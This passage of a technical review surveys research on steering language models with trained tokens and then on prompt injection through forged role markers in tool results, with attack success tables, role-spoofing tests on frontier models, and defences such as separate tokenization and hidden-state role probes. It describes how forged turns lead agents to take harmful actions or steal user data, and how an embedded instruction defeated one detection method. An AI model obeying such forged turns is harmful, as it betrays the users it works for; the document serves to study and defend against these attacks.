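summed over the behaviour tokens b in its training, where e is a token's embedding. The cosine is zero when two vectors are at right angles, so the penalty keeps "and" from turning into a copy of some behaviour. In one version, which started from the embedding of the ordinary word "and", the penalty raised accuracy on combinations with new behaviours from 55.2% to 70.8%.

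Training for "and" used pairs drawn from 11 behaviours and left out four (German, title case, 70 to 90 words, and three sentences). The next table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. An answer counts as correct only if it shows every requested behaviour. "Held out" means that at least one requested behaviour was among the four left out. The last column gives the difference between the best and worst orders for three behaviours, averaged over combinations.

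| Method | Two behaviours | Two, held out | Three behaviours | Three, held out | Spread for three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in words | 90.7% | 71.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% | 18.1 |
| Tokens side by side | 81.3% | 62.1% | 59.6% | 33.2% | 55.8 |
| Tokens with the ordinary word "and" | 82.9% | 66.4% | 68.8% | 47.1% | 40.7 |
| Tokens with the trained "and" | 90.9% | 76.9% | 83.1% | 59.5% | 25.5 |
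| Trained "and" plus instructions | 92.2% | 76.3% | 87.9% | 62.9% | 15.2 |
| Merged adapters | 81.5% | 44.8% | 58.4% | 17.6% | – |

The trained "and" clearly has an effect that the ordinary word doesn't. It also works for three behaviours, although it was trained only on pairs. A developer could therefore add a behaviour by training one token, without retraining the rest. The adapters performed much worse, but they were trained separately and merged afterwards, so this result doesn't show how well an adapter trained on combinations would work.

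The four held-out behaviours were new only to the "and" token. Each had its own token, trained on 50,000 examples like the others, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can follow a tag it has never trained on. Accuracy was lower in the held-out columns because these combinations are harder, not because the model failed to generalise. Instructions in words needed no such training and lost accuracy too. Title case, for example, fits awkwardly with German, which has its own rules for capitals.

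The advantage of tokens over instructions also depends on the model. With three behaviours, at least one of them held out, tokens beat instructions by about 5 points on two Qwen models and by 3 on SmolLM3. The two methods were roughly equal on two Llama models, and tokens were 2 to 3 points worse on OLMo and Gemma. Using both together beat instructions alone on all seven models, by 2 to 13 points. This more dependable result suggests that tokens and instructions each contribute something the other lacks.

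Tokens are still sensitive to order. On Qwen3-8B, they had a larger spread than instructions for three behaviours, both in the table and in a second, slightly lower set of figures in the same study. On Qwen3-14B, the spread for three behaviours fell to 13.9 points with tokens alone and 6.2 points with tokens and instructions together.

The researchers then trained a token for replies in JSON and combined it with three others on the 14-billion-parameter model. Tokens alone were right 53.5% of the time, with a 60-point spread across orders, while instructions were right 64.4% of the time. Using both raised accuracy to 67.5%, with a spread of 25.5 points. Without instructions, the result for four behaviours depends mostly on the order, which makes it hard to accept that "and" has learned a general operation in that case. Radevski and colleagues take the modest decline from two behaviours to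 four as strong evidence that it has.

### Controls from outside the main model

Two earlier methods added controls to GPT-2 without retraining it or adding a tag to its input. In the 2019 method, PPLM, a small attribute model, which can be as simple as a list of words, estimates how well the text fits a topic or tone. Before GPT-2 chooses each token, the software makes three to ten small adjustments to the vectors stored for earlier tokens, each calculated to raise the estimate. A further term in the calculation keeps the predictions close to GPT-2's usual ones, because without it the text soon degenerates.

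Human raters judged 47% of PPLM's passages to be on the requested topic, compared with 11% of ordinary GPT-2's, but average fluency was lower, at 3.39 out of 5 instead of 3.60. Controlling tone reduced fluency more, from 3.54 to 2.79, while the share of passages with the right tone rose from 19% to 40%. When PPLM generated several passages and kept the best, 74% had the right tone and fluency was 3.29.

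PPLM was also slow. Krause and colleagues measured 3.1 seconds per token with a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, compared with 0.06 seconds for the model alone. A 256-token passage took about 13 minutes with PPLM, 24 seconds with their own method, GeDi, and 15 seconds with the model alone.

GeDi uses a smaller model that has trained with tags as a guide for the larger one. At each step the guide evaluates every possible next token under the desired tag c and under its opposite. Bayes' rule converts the comparison into a probability that the text fits c, and the software adjusts the main model's prediction:

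p(next) ∝ p_main(next | text) · p_guide(c | text, next)^ω

The exponent ω sets how strongly the guide steers. As an invented example, suppose the text so far is neutral and the guide was trained on film reviews. It gives "cinematic" a probability of 8% under both the positive and the negative tag, so the word's probability of being positive is 50%, and it gains nothing over other neutral words. "Wonderful" has a probability of 4% under the positive tag and 1% under the negative, so its probability of being positive is 80%. Comparing the two tags therefore cancels the guide's preference for film vocabulary but keeps the tone. When the guide steered GPT-2 as it continued book openings, raters thought 2% to 16% of the results resembled film reviews, depending on the tone and the guide's training.

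The method also reduced toxicity from 1.45 to below 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 3, with no loss of writing quality. Topic control lowered quality by up to 0.23 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

GeDi also provides some evidence that a new tag can take its meaning from the word used for it. One guide model trained on four news topics, with a topic name in front of each text and a label marking whether the two matched. It could then steer GPT-2 towards "space", "climate" and other topics that had never served as tags. Krause and colleagues attribute this to the meanings already in the words' embeddings. CTRL, which had trained with many more tags, struggled with new ones in their comparison. GeDi's new tags worked best after short, neutral prompts and less well after longer ones, as expected if a tag is one clue among several.

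*Plug-and-Blend* (Lin and Riedl, 2021) extended GeDi to several topics. It multiplies together one guide factor per topic, each raised to its own exponent, so the order of the topics has no effect. Stronger control made the sentences less probable under the main model, a sign of reduced fluency, and the probability fell faster once the control strength passed twice GeDi's usual setting.

### When a new tag needs retraining

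Retraining is usually unnecessary if the model already behaves correctly when asked in words. A developer can test several wordings and, if they all work, use the best one as the tag. If only some work, the model has the ability but is sensitive to phrasing, and a learned embedding can replace the wordings with one fixed form. The embedding probably won't add much ability, because self-distillation trains it to reproduce what the model already does when given the instruction. For single behaviours on Qwen3-8B, steering tokens scored 92.0% and instructions scored 91.7%.

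Training an embedding also requires access to the model's internals, and the embedding works only with that model, so each new version needs its own. Developers who use a closed model through an ordinary interface may have to use words instead.

If the best wording fails, the model may lack the skill or the concept, and the developer has to change some parameters. Training an adapter is a sensible first attempt. The training examples should cover the subjects and formats in which people will use the tag, or the model may learn the examples' subject along with the behaviour. Repeating pretraining for a tag that sets language, length or tone is hard to justify when cheaper methods work well.

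The case for retraining is stronger when a tag has to work despite text that conflicts with it. Adding a new embedding doesn't change how the frozen model weighs its inputs, whereas FAST and StruQ both changed the model's parameters to make it rely less on misleading text. The steering-token experiments used only ordinary questions, so they don't show how well such tokens would work against hostile prompts.

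A new role tag needs this kind of training most. Suppose a developer adds a role for saved notes, which the model may consult but must not obey. Explaining this rule in the prompt is a poor substitute for training, since the models Laddha and colleagues tested did not follow a ranking explained in the prompt reliably enough. The developer has to train the model on notes that contain convincing instructions, so that it learns not to follow them.

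## Does a forged tag work like a real one?

Role tags protect a model only if outsiders can't put their own text under someone else's tag. A marker that an outsider types into a web page or email may reach the model as a reserved token, in which case nothing in the marker itself shows that it is forged. It may instead arrive as ordinary tokens, whose ids always differ from the genuine ones, so a model could in principle ignore every such imitation.

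### The same text in two encodings

Zhan and colleagues measured the difference between these two cases in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*. They used InjecAgent, a test in which an agent working on a user's task reads a tool result that contains an outsider's instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent's next step calls the tool that the outsider named. The instruction called for a harmful action in 400 cases (direct harm) and for the user's data in another 400 (data stealing). Each tool result included a forged block that appeared to end the tool's message and open a new one containing the instruction.

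The researchers prepared each case in four versions.

- **Reserved:** the forged markers reach the model as reserved tokens.
- **Split:** the same markers reach it as ordinary tokens.
- **Matched:** the markers keep their reserved ids, but the software cuts ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result into unusually small pieces until the prompt has as many tokens as the split version.
- **Plain:** the instruction has role names in ordinary words and no markers.

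The first three versions decode to identical text. The matched version serves as a control, because splitting the markers removes the reserved ids but also adds 7 to 33 tokens to the prompt, which might affect the model on its own. Zhan and colleagues define the identity gap as

gap = success rate (matched) − success rate (split)

The table gives attack success rates, averaged over three to five runs, and the gap in percentage points.

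| Model | Attack | Plain | Split | Matched | Reserved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 41.6% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct harm | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Data stealing | 53.4% | 49.1% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 60.0 |
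| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 8.0% | 27.2% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 57.8% | 39.3% | 78.6% | 76.9% | 39.3 |

The extra tokens made almost no difference, since the matched version stayed within 1.7 points of the reserved one throughout. The reserved ids made a difference of 39 to 66 points on three of the four model families. On Qwen3-8B, the difference was 8 points for direct harm and indistinguishable from zero for data stealing.

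Qwen3-8B responded mostly to the spelling of the markers. For direct harm, the instruction in plain words succeeded 20.4% of the time. Adding the markers as ordinary text raised this to 75.3%, and giving them their reserved ids added 9.5 points. Capitalizing one letter in each split marker lowered success on this model by 39 points, but changed it by less than 5 points on the other three families. On Llama, the attack succeeded less often with markers in ordinary text than with no markers.

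Qwen's small gap changed with the model and the forged text. On the larger Qwen3-32B, the direct-harm gap was 18 points. Two other forged blocks, which the researchers wrote in advance, gave gaps of about zero and 19 points on Qwen3-8B, compared with 55 and 62 on Llama. A developer who measured the gap with only one forged text could therefore get a misleading figure for some models.

### When the model works out the turn for itself

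Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues turned the reasoning off, the gap in direct-harm success rates between attacks with reserved ids and attacks with split markers grew from 8 points to 50. The success rate rose slightly with reserved ids and fell from 75.3% to 35.8% with split markers.

A reserved token seems to make Qwen treat the text as a new turn without deliberating. Given only the tag's spelling, the model has to infer whether a new turn has begun, and it often wrongly reasons that one has. Turning reasoning off on GLM-4.5 similarly cut the success of attacks without reserved ids by 60% to 99%, and that of attacks with them by 5% to 16%. More reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily protect a model against forged tags.

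The forged marker's effect also doesn't seem to come from the high rank of a system message. The forged block in the main tests opened a system message, but on Qwen3-8B and Llama the gap changed by less than 3 points when it opened a user message instead. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Llama 3.1 8B followed a genuine system message in only 10% of conflicts with the user. The forged system message succeeded 98% of the time on the same model, so the system role can't explain its success.

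The forged turn's position may have helped. A forged turn in a tool result comes after the user's real request, and Laddha and colleagues found that Qwen 3 usually follows the later of two conflicting messages.

### Why an earlier test found no effect

Before this study, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, had run nearly the same comparison on Qwen3-8B and found no effect. Splitting the forged markers into single characters changed the probability of the attacker's intended tool call from 100.00% to 99.99%, while removing the markers' brackets lowered it to 0.05%. They concluded that the model responds to text that looks like a tag, whether or not it contains reserved tokens.

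Zhan and colleagues applied the same character-by-character split to their own cases, which cut the share of successful attacks on Qwen3-8B by 54 percentage points. They then repeated the earlier measurement, using only cases in which the attack worked with reserved ids and failed in plain words, as Deng and colleagues had done. They supplied the opening of a tool call and measured the probability that the model would name the attacker's tool next.

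| Model | Reserved ids | Split into characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.998% | 99.860% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.52% | 55.72% |

The earlier result reappears on Qwen because of a ceiling effect. The probability was above 99% in every Qwen case.

Qwen's probabilities are so close to 100% that the drop looks small, but it is easier to see in odds. On Qwen, the odds of the attacker's tool fell from about 50,000:1 to about 700:1, a factor of 70. On Llama, they fell from 21:1 to 1.3:1, a factor of 17. These odds are rough because they come from average probabilities, but splitting the markers clearly had a large effect on Qwen too.

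This kind of measurement also can't show when the model would have made no tool call on its own, because the software has already begun one. Replies with no tool call are common. In a test of Qwen3-8B with split markers, turning off the reasoning raised the share of such replies from 25% to 64%.

The test with capital letters confirms Deng and colleagues' finding that a tag's appearance matters on Qwen3-8B, but they wrongly concluded that the reserved ids add nothing.

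### Where the authority comes from

A reserved token and its spelled-out copy differ in id, embedding and number of tokens. To isolate the embedding's effect, Zhan and colleagues kept the token sequence unchanged and replaced only the vector the model received at each forged marker. The table gives success rates for direct harm.

| Vector at the marker | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own | 84.1% | 98.2% |
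| Average of the vectors for its spelled-out pieces | 76.9% | 58.4% |
| That of a selected ordinary token | 78.2% | 98.4% |
| That of a different reserved token | 86.9% | 96.1% |
| None (marker split into ordinary tokens) | 78.2% | 39.8% |

The Llama result is clearer, because splitting the markers weakened the attack by only 6 points on Qwen in this experiment. A single vector restored the full attack, and a vector other than the marker's own also worked.

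Zhan and colleagues suggest that during chat training the reserved vector becomes a learned signal that a new turn with instructions has begun. But the last replacement used the end-of-text token on Qwen, and on Llama a token that marks calls to built-in tools. Neither opens a user's turn, so the models may respond to a broader signal that the text has reached a structural boundary.

The researchers compared three models before and after chat training to see whether the training creates the effect. Models without chat training can't complete the agent test because they don't end their turns, so the software again wrote the opening of a tool call and compared the scores for the attacker's tool and the user's. If the reserved ids raise the attacker's lead by d on average, they multiply the odds of the attacker's tool over the user's by exp(d).

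| Model | Before chat training | After chat training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | × 1.2 | × 2,490 |
| Qwen3-8B | × 0.6 | × 2.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | × 0.07 | × 1.4 |

Before chat training, reserved ids either helped the attack little or weakened it. After chat training, they helped it on all three models, as the trained-in view predicts. Training a model to follow genuine turn markers therefore also makes forged ones more effective, if they use the right ids.

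The factor of 1.4 looks small beside Seed-OSS's 59-point gap in the agent test. The measurement can't detect missing tool calls, and it used the opening of a tool call in Qwen's format, which Seed-OSS doesn't use. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than its size.

### Keeping reserved ids out of tool results

The gap also appeared in AgentDojo, where an attack counts as successful only if the agent achieves the attacker's goal over a whole task. Across 409 pairs of user and attacker tasks, the gap was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B. These figures are smaller partly because fewer attacks succeed in AgentDojo. On Llama's banking tasks, splitting the markers reduced the attack success rate from 22.5% to 6.7%.

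A developer who runs an open model can split the markers with a tokenizer option, but the option works only on tokens that the model's configuration marks as special. In 33 of 67 configurations, tool markers are listed as ordinary additions to the vocabulary, so the option misses between 1 and 19 of them in each. These 33 configurations cover 255 of the 400 popular chat models in the survey. Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss are among the models that do not have this problem.

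Zhan and colleagues also tested forged blocks made only from these unprotected tokens. The gap was 9 to 20 points on all four models that have such tokens. The blocks were 18 to 51 points less effective than a forged system message, but they work in the place where an agent reads strangers' text.

The researchers' remedy is to tokenize trusted and untrusted text separately:

ids = enc(text before) + enc₀(tool result) + enc(text after)

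Here + joins the lists, and enc₀ is a copy of the tokenizer without the table of marker spellings, so it treats every marker as plain text. Unlike StruQ's filter, it deletes nothing. The software has to pass on the token ids themselves, because converting them back into text and tokenizing the whole prompt again would turn the markers into reserved tokens.

The change interferes little with ordinary use. It left every token the same in 545 harmless tool results from AgentDojo. Agents completed 69.0% of ordinary tasks with the change and 64.9% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the change requires software that records which text is untrusted.

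This defence blocks the easiest attack, but attackers who adapt to it can recover much of their lost success. Stopping the other attacks depends on how the model treats ordinary text.

### Look-alike turns on frontier models

Edelman and colleagues studied that remaining problem in closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In their tests, forged markers always reached the model as ordinary tokens. Their attacks, which they call role spoofing, combined forged markers with text that read like a real exchange between a user and an assistant.

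A low success rate in such a test could mean that the model recognised the forgery, or that it would have refused the same request from anyone. To tell these apart, the researchers measured two success rates on more than 100 random pairs of tasks from AgentDojo's office suite. In the control, the user openly made the attacker's request after the first task was finished. In the attack, the same request appeared in a forged user turn inside a tool result. Dividing the attack rate by the control rate shows how close the forged turn came to working like a real one.

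| Model | Genuine user turn | Forged user turn | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

On four of the six models, the forged turn worked about as well as the real one. For Claude Opus 5, it worked 104% as well, but the margin of error includes 100%, so the difference may be due to chance. The model carried out only 29.7% of the forged requests, but this isn't evidence that it resists forgery, because it carried out no more of them when a genuine user made them.

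The conditions favoured the attacker, who could put any characters into the tool result. Real tools often return data in a format that rewrites quotation marks and line breaks, which damages a forged tag. When Edelman and colleagues used AgentDojo's standard format, the attack failed on Claude Opus 5 but reached a ratio of 87% on GPT-5.4. With JSON, another common format, the ratio was 84% on Claude Opus 5 and 83% on GPT-5.4. A tool's output format can evidently stop some forgeries, but not reliably.

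Some requests in AgentDojo are obviously malicious, so the researchers also built a simpler test that drew the user's and the attacker's tasks from the same pool. The models therefore couldn't tell from a request's content who had made it. Forged turns succeeded at least 98.5% of the time on five of six models and 72.5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Edelman and colleagues note that frontier models have become more resistant to many injection attacks. That resistance evidently doesn't extend to forged turns.

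### How both results can be true

Zhan and colleagues found that forged tags lose most of their effect on three of four model families when they arrive as ordinary tokens. Edelman and colleagues found that forged tags made only of ordinary tokens work nearly as well as real user turns. The studies used different baselines. Zhan's identity gap measures how much a reserved id adds to a forged tag, while Edelman's ratio compares forged tags without reserved ids to real user turns. Edelman's study had no forged tags with reserved ids.

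The remaining risk can be serious even when the gap is large, since split markers still succeeded in 11% to 90% of cases in the first study. Edelman and colleagues also put more work into the surrounding text, which imitated a longer exchange, whereas the main tests in the other study used one fixed block per model family.

The six models in the second study are also newer and more capable than Qwen3-8B, which could use its reasoning to make up for a missing id. Frontier models may do the same when a forged tag is a good enough imitation, but this is a guess, since neither study tested it on closed models.

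Splitting the markers is worthwhile for a developer who runs an open model, because it takes little work and stops most of the basic attack on some models. But it can't be relied on to protect a model that also responds to the marker spelled out in ordinary tokens. It would have had nothing to remove in Edelman and colleagues' attack, which used no reserved ids.

### Asking a model who said what

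Edelman and colleagues next separated the two parts of their attack. They gave a model a conversation, picked a short phrase that appeared in it only once, and asked whether the message containing that phrase was a tool result. They compared the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" with the correct answer. The test included no task or harmful request, so a wrong answer could come only from a mistake about the source.

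One version of the test used misleading content without false markers. The researchers merged several real messages into one, so that a user's text, for example, appeared inside a tool result. In the other version, they filled every message with random web text, which gave no clue to its sender, and put imitation markers around part of it. They tried several styles of marker and reported the most effective one for each model.

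Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever misled by content but often accepted false markers, while GPT-5.4 was misled by content more often than by markers. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they can't support a firm ranking of models. But they suggest why the combined attack works so widely: a forgery with both false markers and misleading content can succeed whichever one a model relies on.

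### A rule that training may never test

A reliable rule for identifying the speaker is to find the most recent reserved start marker and read the role name after it. Edelman and colleagues proved that a network with only two layers of attention could follow this rule. They also showed that, with different weights, the same network could follow two unreliable rules.

| Rule | Ordinary conversation | Misleading content | False markers | Both |
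|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by content | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Trust any start marker | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Trust only reserved start markers | Right | Right | Right | Right |

All three rules work on ordinary conversations. Training on misleading content penalises the first rule but can't separate the other two. In the two-layer network, the reason is visible in one formula. When the network looks for the current role, it gives position j the score

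κ·j + β·(nⱼ + sⱼ + η·fⱼ)

The first term favours later positions. In the brackets, nⱼ is 1 if the token is the name of a user or tool role, sⱼ is close to 1 if a reserved start marker comes directly before it, and fⱼ is close to 1 if an imitation marker does. The constant β is large enough to outweigh differences in position.

A role name after a reserved marker gets 2β from the brackets, and one after an imitation gets (1 + η)·β. If η is 0, the reserved marker takes precedence. If η is 1, the two tie and the later one takes precedence, which in an attack is the forgery. But when the training data contains no imitation markers, fⱼ is zero everywhere, so the loss doesn't depend on η and training does not push it towards 0.

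The proof shows what a network could do, but not what training produces. To study training, the researchers built small two-layer models and trained them in three stages that imitate how a chat model is made.

1. For 500 steps, the models learned from streams of artificial tokens in which each role had its own typical vocabulary. Nine tenths of the texts had no markers. The rest had markers made of ordinary tokens, like the written dialogues in web text.
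2. For 200 steps, they trained on conversations with reserved markers.
3. For 400 steps, half of the texts also contained misleading content, such as a tool message with a user's typical tokens, while the correct response still followed the true role.

After the second stage, the models handled ordinary conversations almost perfectly and ignored false markers, but they were vulnerable to misleading content. After the third stage, they resisted misleading content but became vulnerable to false markers. The attack that combined false markers with misleading content remained effective, with only a slight drop.

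The models' attention changed in the same way. After the second stage, it went mainly to nearby content. After the third, it went to the latest role name that followed a start marker, genuine or not. The extra training had stopped the models from relying on nearby content, but it had strengthened their reliance on a cue that can be forged.

### Training against one kind of forgery

Models in practical use are far larger, so Edelman and colleagues repeated the last stage on Qwen3.5-27B, using the questions about who said what. They fine-tuned one adapter on examples with misleading content and another on examples with false markers. The test used forgeries and question wordings that were in neither adapter's training data. The table gives the share of correct answers.

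| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on false markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each adapter fully learned its own task, including on new examples of the same kind, but almost nothing carried over to the other adapter's task. Training on misleading content helped somewhat with imitations of foreign markers but not at all with imitations of Qwen's own.

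A perfect score against one kind of forgery therefore may not predict how well a model resists another. StruQ's results fit this, since its training included imitation markers and the model then resisted near-copies it hadn't seen. Training on both kinds together is an obvious next step, but Edelman and colleagues did not report trying it with Qwen. They warn that even training on every attack in their study might leave the model open to more sophisticated forgeries.

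### Comparing the model's role signal with the record

The server inserts the real role markers, so it has a record of every message's true role. A developer can check whether the model's internal role signal matches that record, instead of training the model to identify roles correctly every time.

Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who had sent each part of a tool result. This worked well when the attacker didn't expect it. The models named the wrong sender for exactly the parts that had fooled them. But the extra questions require a lot of computation, and an attacker can include an instruction about how to answer them, which reduced detection from 100% to 0% on Gemma 4 31B and to 25% on Qwen3.5-27B.

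Their better solution is a probe adapted from the role probes of Ye and colleagues. It estimates, in four steps, whether the model represents each token as part of a tool result.

1. The researchers generate conversations with correct role tags and fill every message with random tokens, so that neither style nor subject can reveal the role.
2. The probe learns to distinguish tool messages from user and assistant messages, using the hidden states from all layers.
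3. In use, it gives every token i in a tool result a probability that the token belongs to someone else.
4. The software raises an alarm if

maxᵢ p(not tool | hᵢ) > T

where hᵢ is the token's hidden state and T is a threshold that the developer sets. Taking the maximum prevents an attacker from lowering the score by surrounding a forged turn with harmless text.

Although the training data contains no attacks, the probe can still react to an attack that relies on style alone, because style shifts the model's own role signal, which the probe measures. Ye and colleagues had trained their probes on single passages, while these probes were trained on whole conversations with many boundaries. Edelman and colleagues credit this change for the improvement.

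The tests covered Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, with attacks that ranged from misleading content alone to complete forged turns. Only attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts were counted. The probes caught more than 99% of these with no false alarms. They also did better than probes trained directly on examples of attacks and the best of more than 100 versions of the earlier role probes. The instruction that had defeated the direct questions did not affect the probes.

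None of the 2,156 clean runs and conversations produced a false alarm, but a sample of that size is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14%. At that rate, an agent that read 10,000 harmless tool results a day would produce about 14 false alarms daily.

A probe needs access to the model's hidden states. The company that runs a closed model can therefore add one, but a developer who uses the model through an ordinary interface can't. Edelman and colleagues note that Anthropic already describes using linear probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5.

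### What role probes cannot catch

A role probe detects only attacks that make the model mistake one role for another. Suppose a web page states a false bank account number and the agent uses it for a payment. The model may correctly represent the text as a tool result throughout, so the probe finds no mismatch. The same is true if the model represents an instruction as part of the page but follows it anyway. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their probes can't catch prompt injection that doesn't involve role spoofing.

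An outside test gives some idea of how much a role signal can miss. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026), of the security company Operant AI, compared five detection methods that read a model's internal state, using 2,000 attacks on each of two open models. One method, an exploratory adaptation of Ye and colleagues' probes, measured how much a passage resembled a system message.

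Each method's score is the chance that it rated a random attack above a random harmless prompt, so guessing would score 0.5. For attacks that succeeded, the role probe scored 0.82 on a Qwen model and 0.80 on a Gemma model. For attacks that failed, it scored 0.63 and 0.76. The role signal is therefore more closely related to whether an attack succeeds than to whether one is present, but these scores are too low for an alarm to rely on the probe alone. A method that tracks how far the model's attention moves away from the user's task scored higher on successful attacks, at 0.95 and 0.89.

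This test doesn't show how well Edelman and colleagues' probes would have done, because those probes are trained on different data and look for a different mismatch. It does illustrate that a developer has to give untrusted text its own role before a probe can detect that the model is treating that text as a different role. Gupta and Tembey put the trusted task and the outside text in the same user message, as many applications do, so the server's record labels both "user". If the outside text contains a forged user turn, the model's role signal matches the record and the probe raises no alarm.

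The probes have also been tested only against a fixed set of attacks. Castillo and colleagues trained attackers against their steered models. Doing the same with the probes would show whether someone can write text that takes over the model while keeping the probe's score low.
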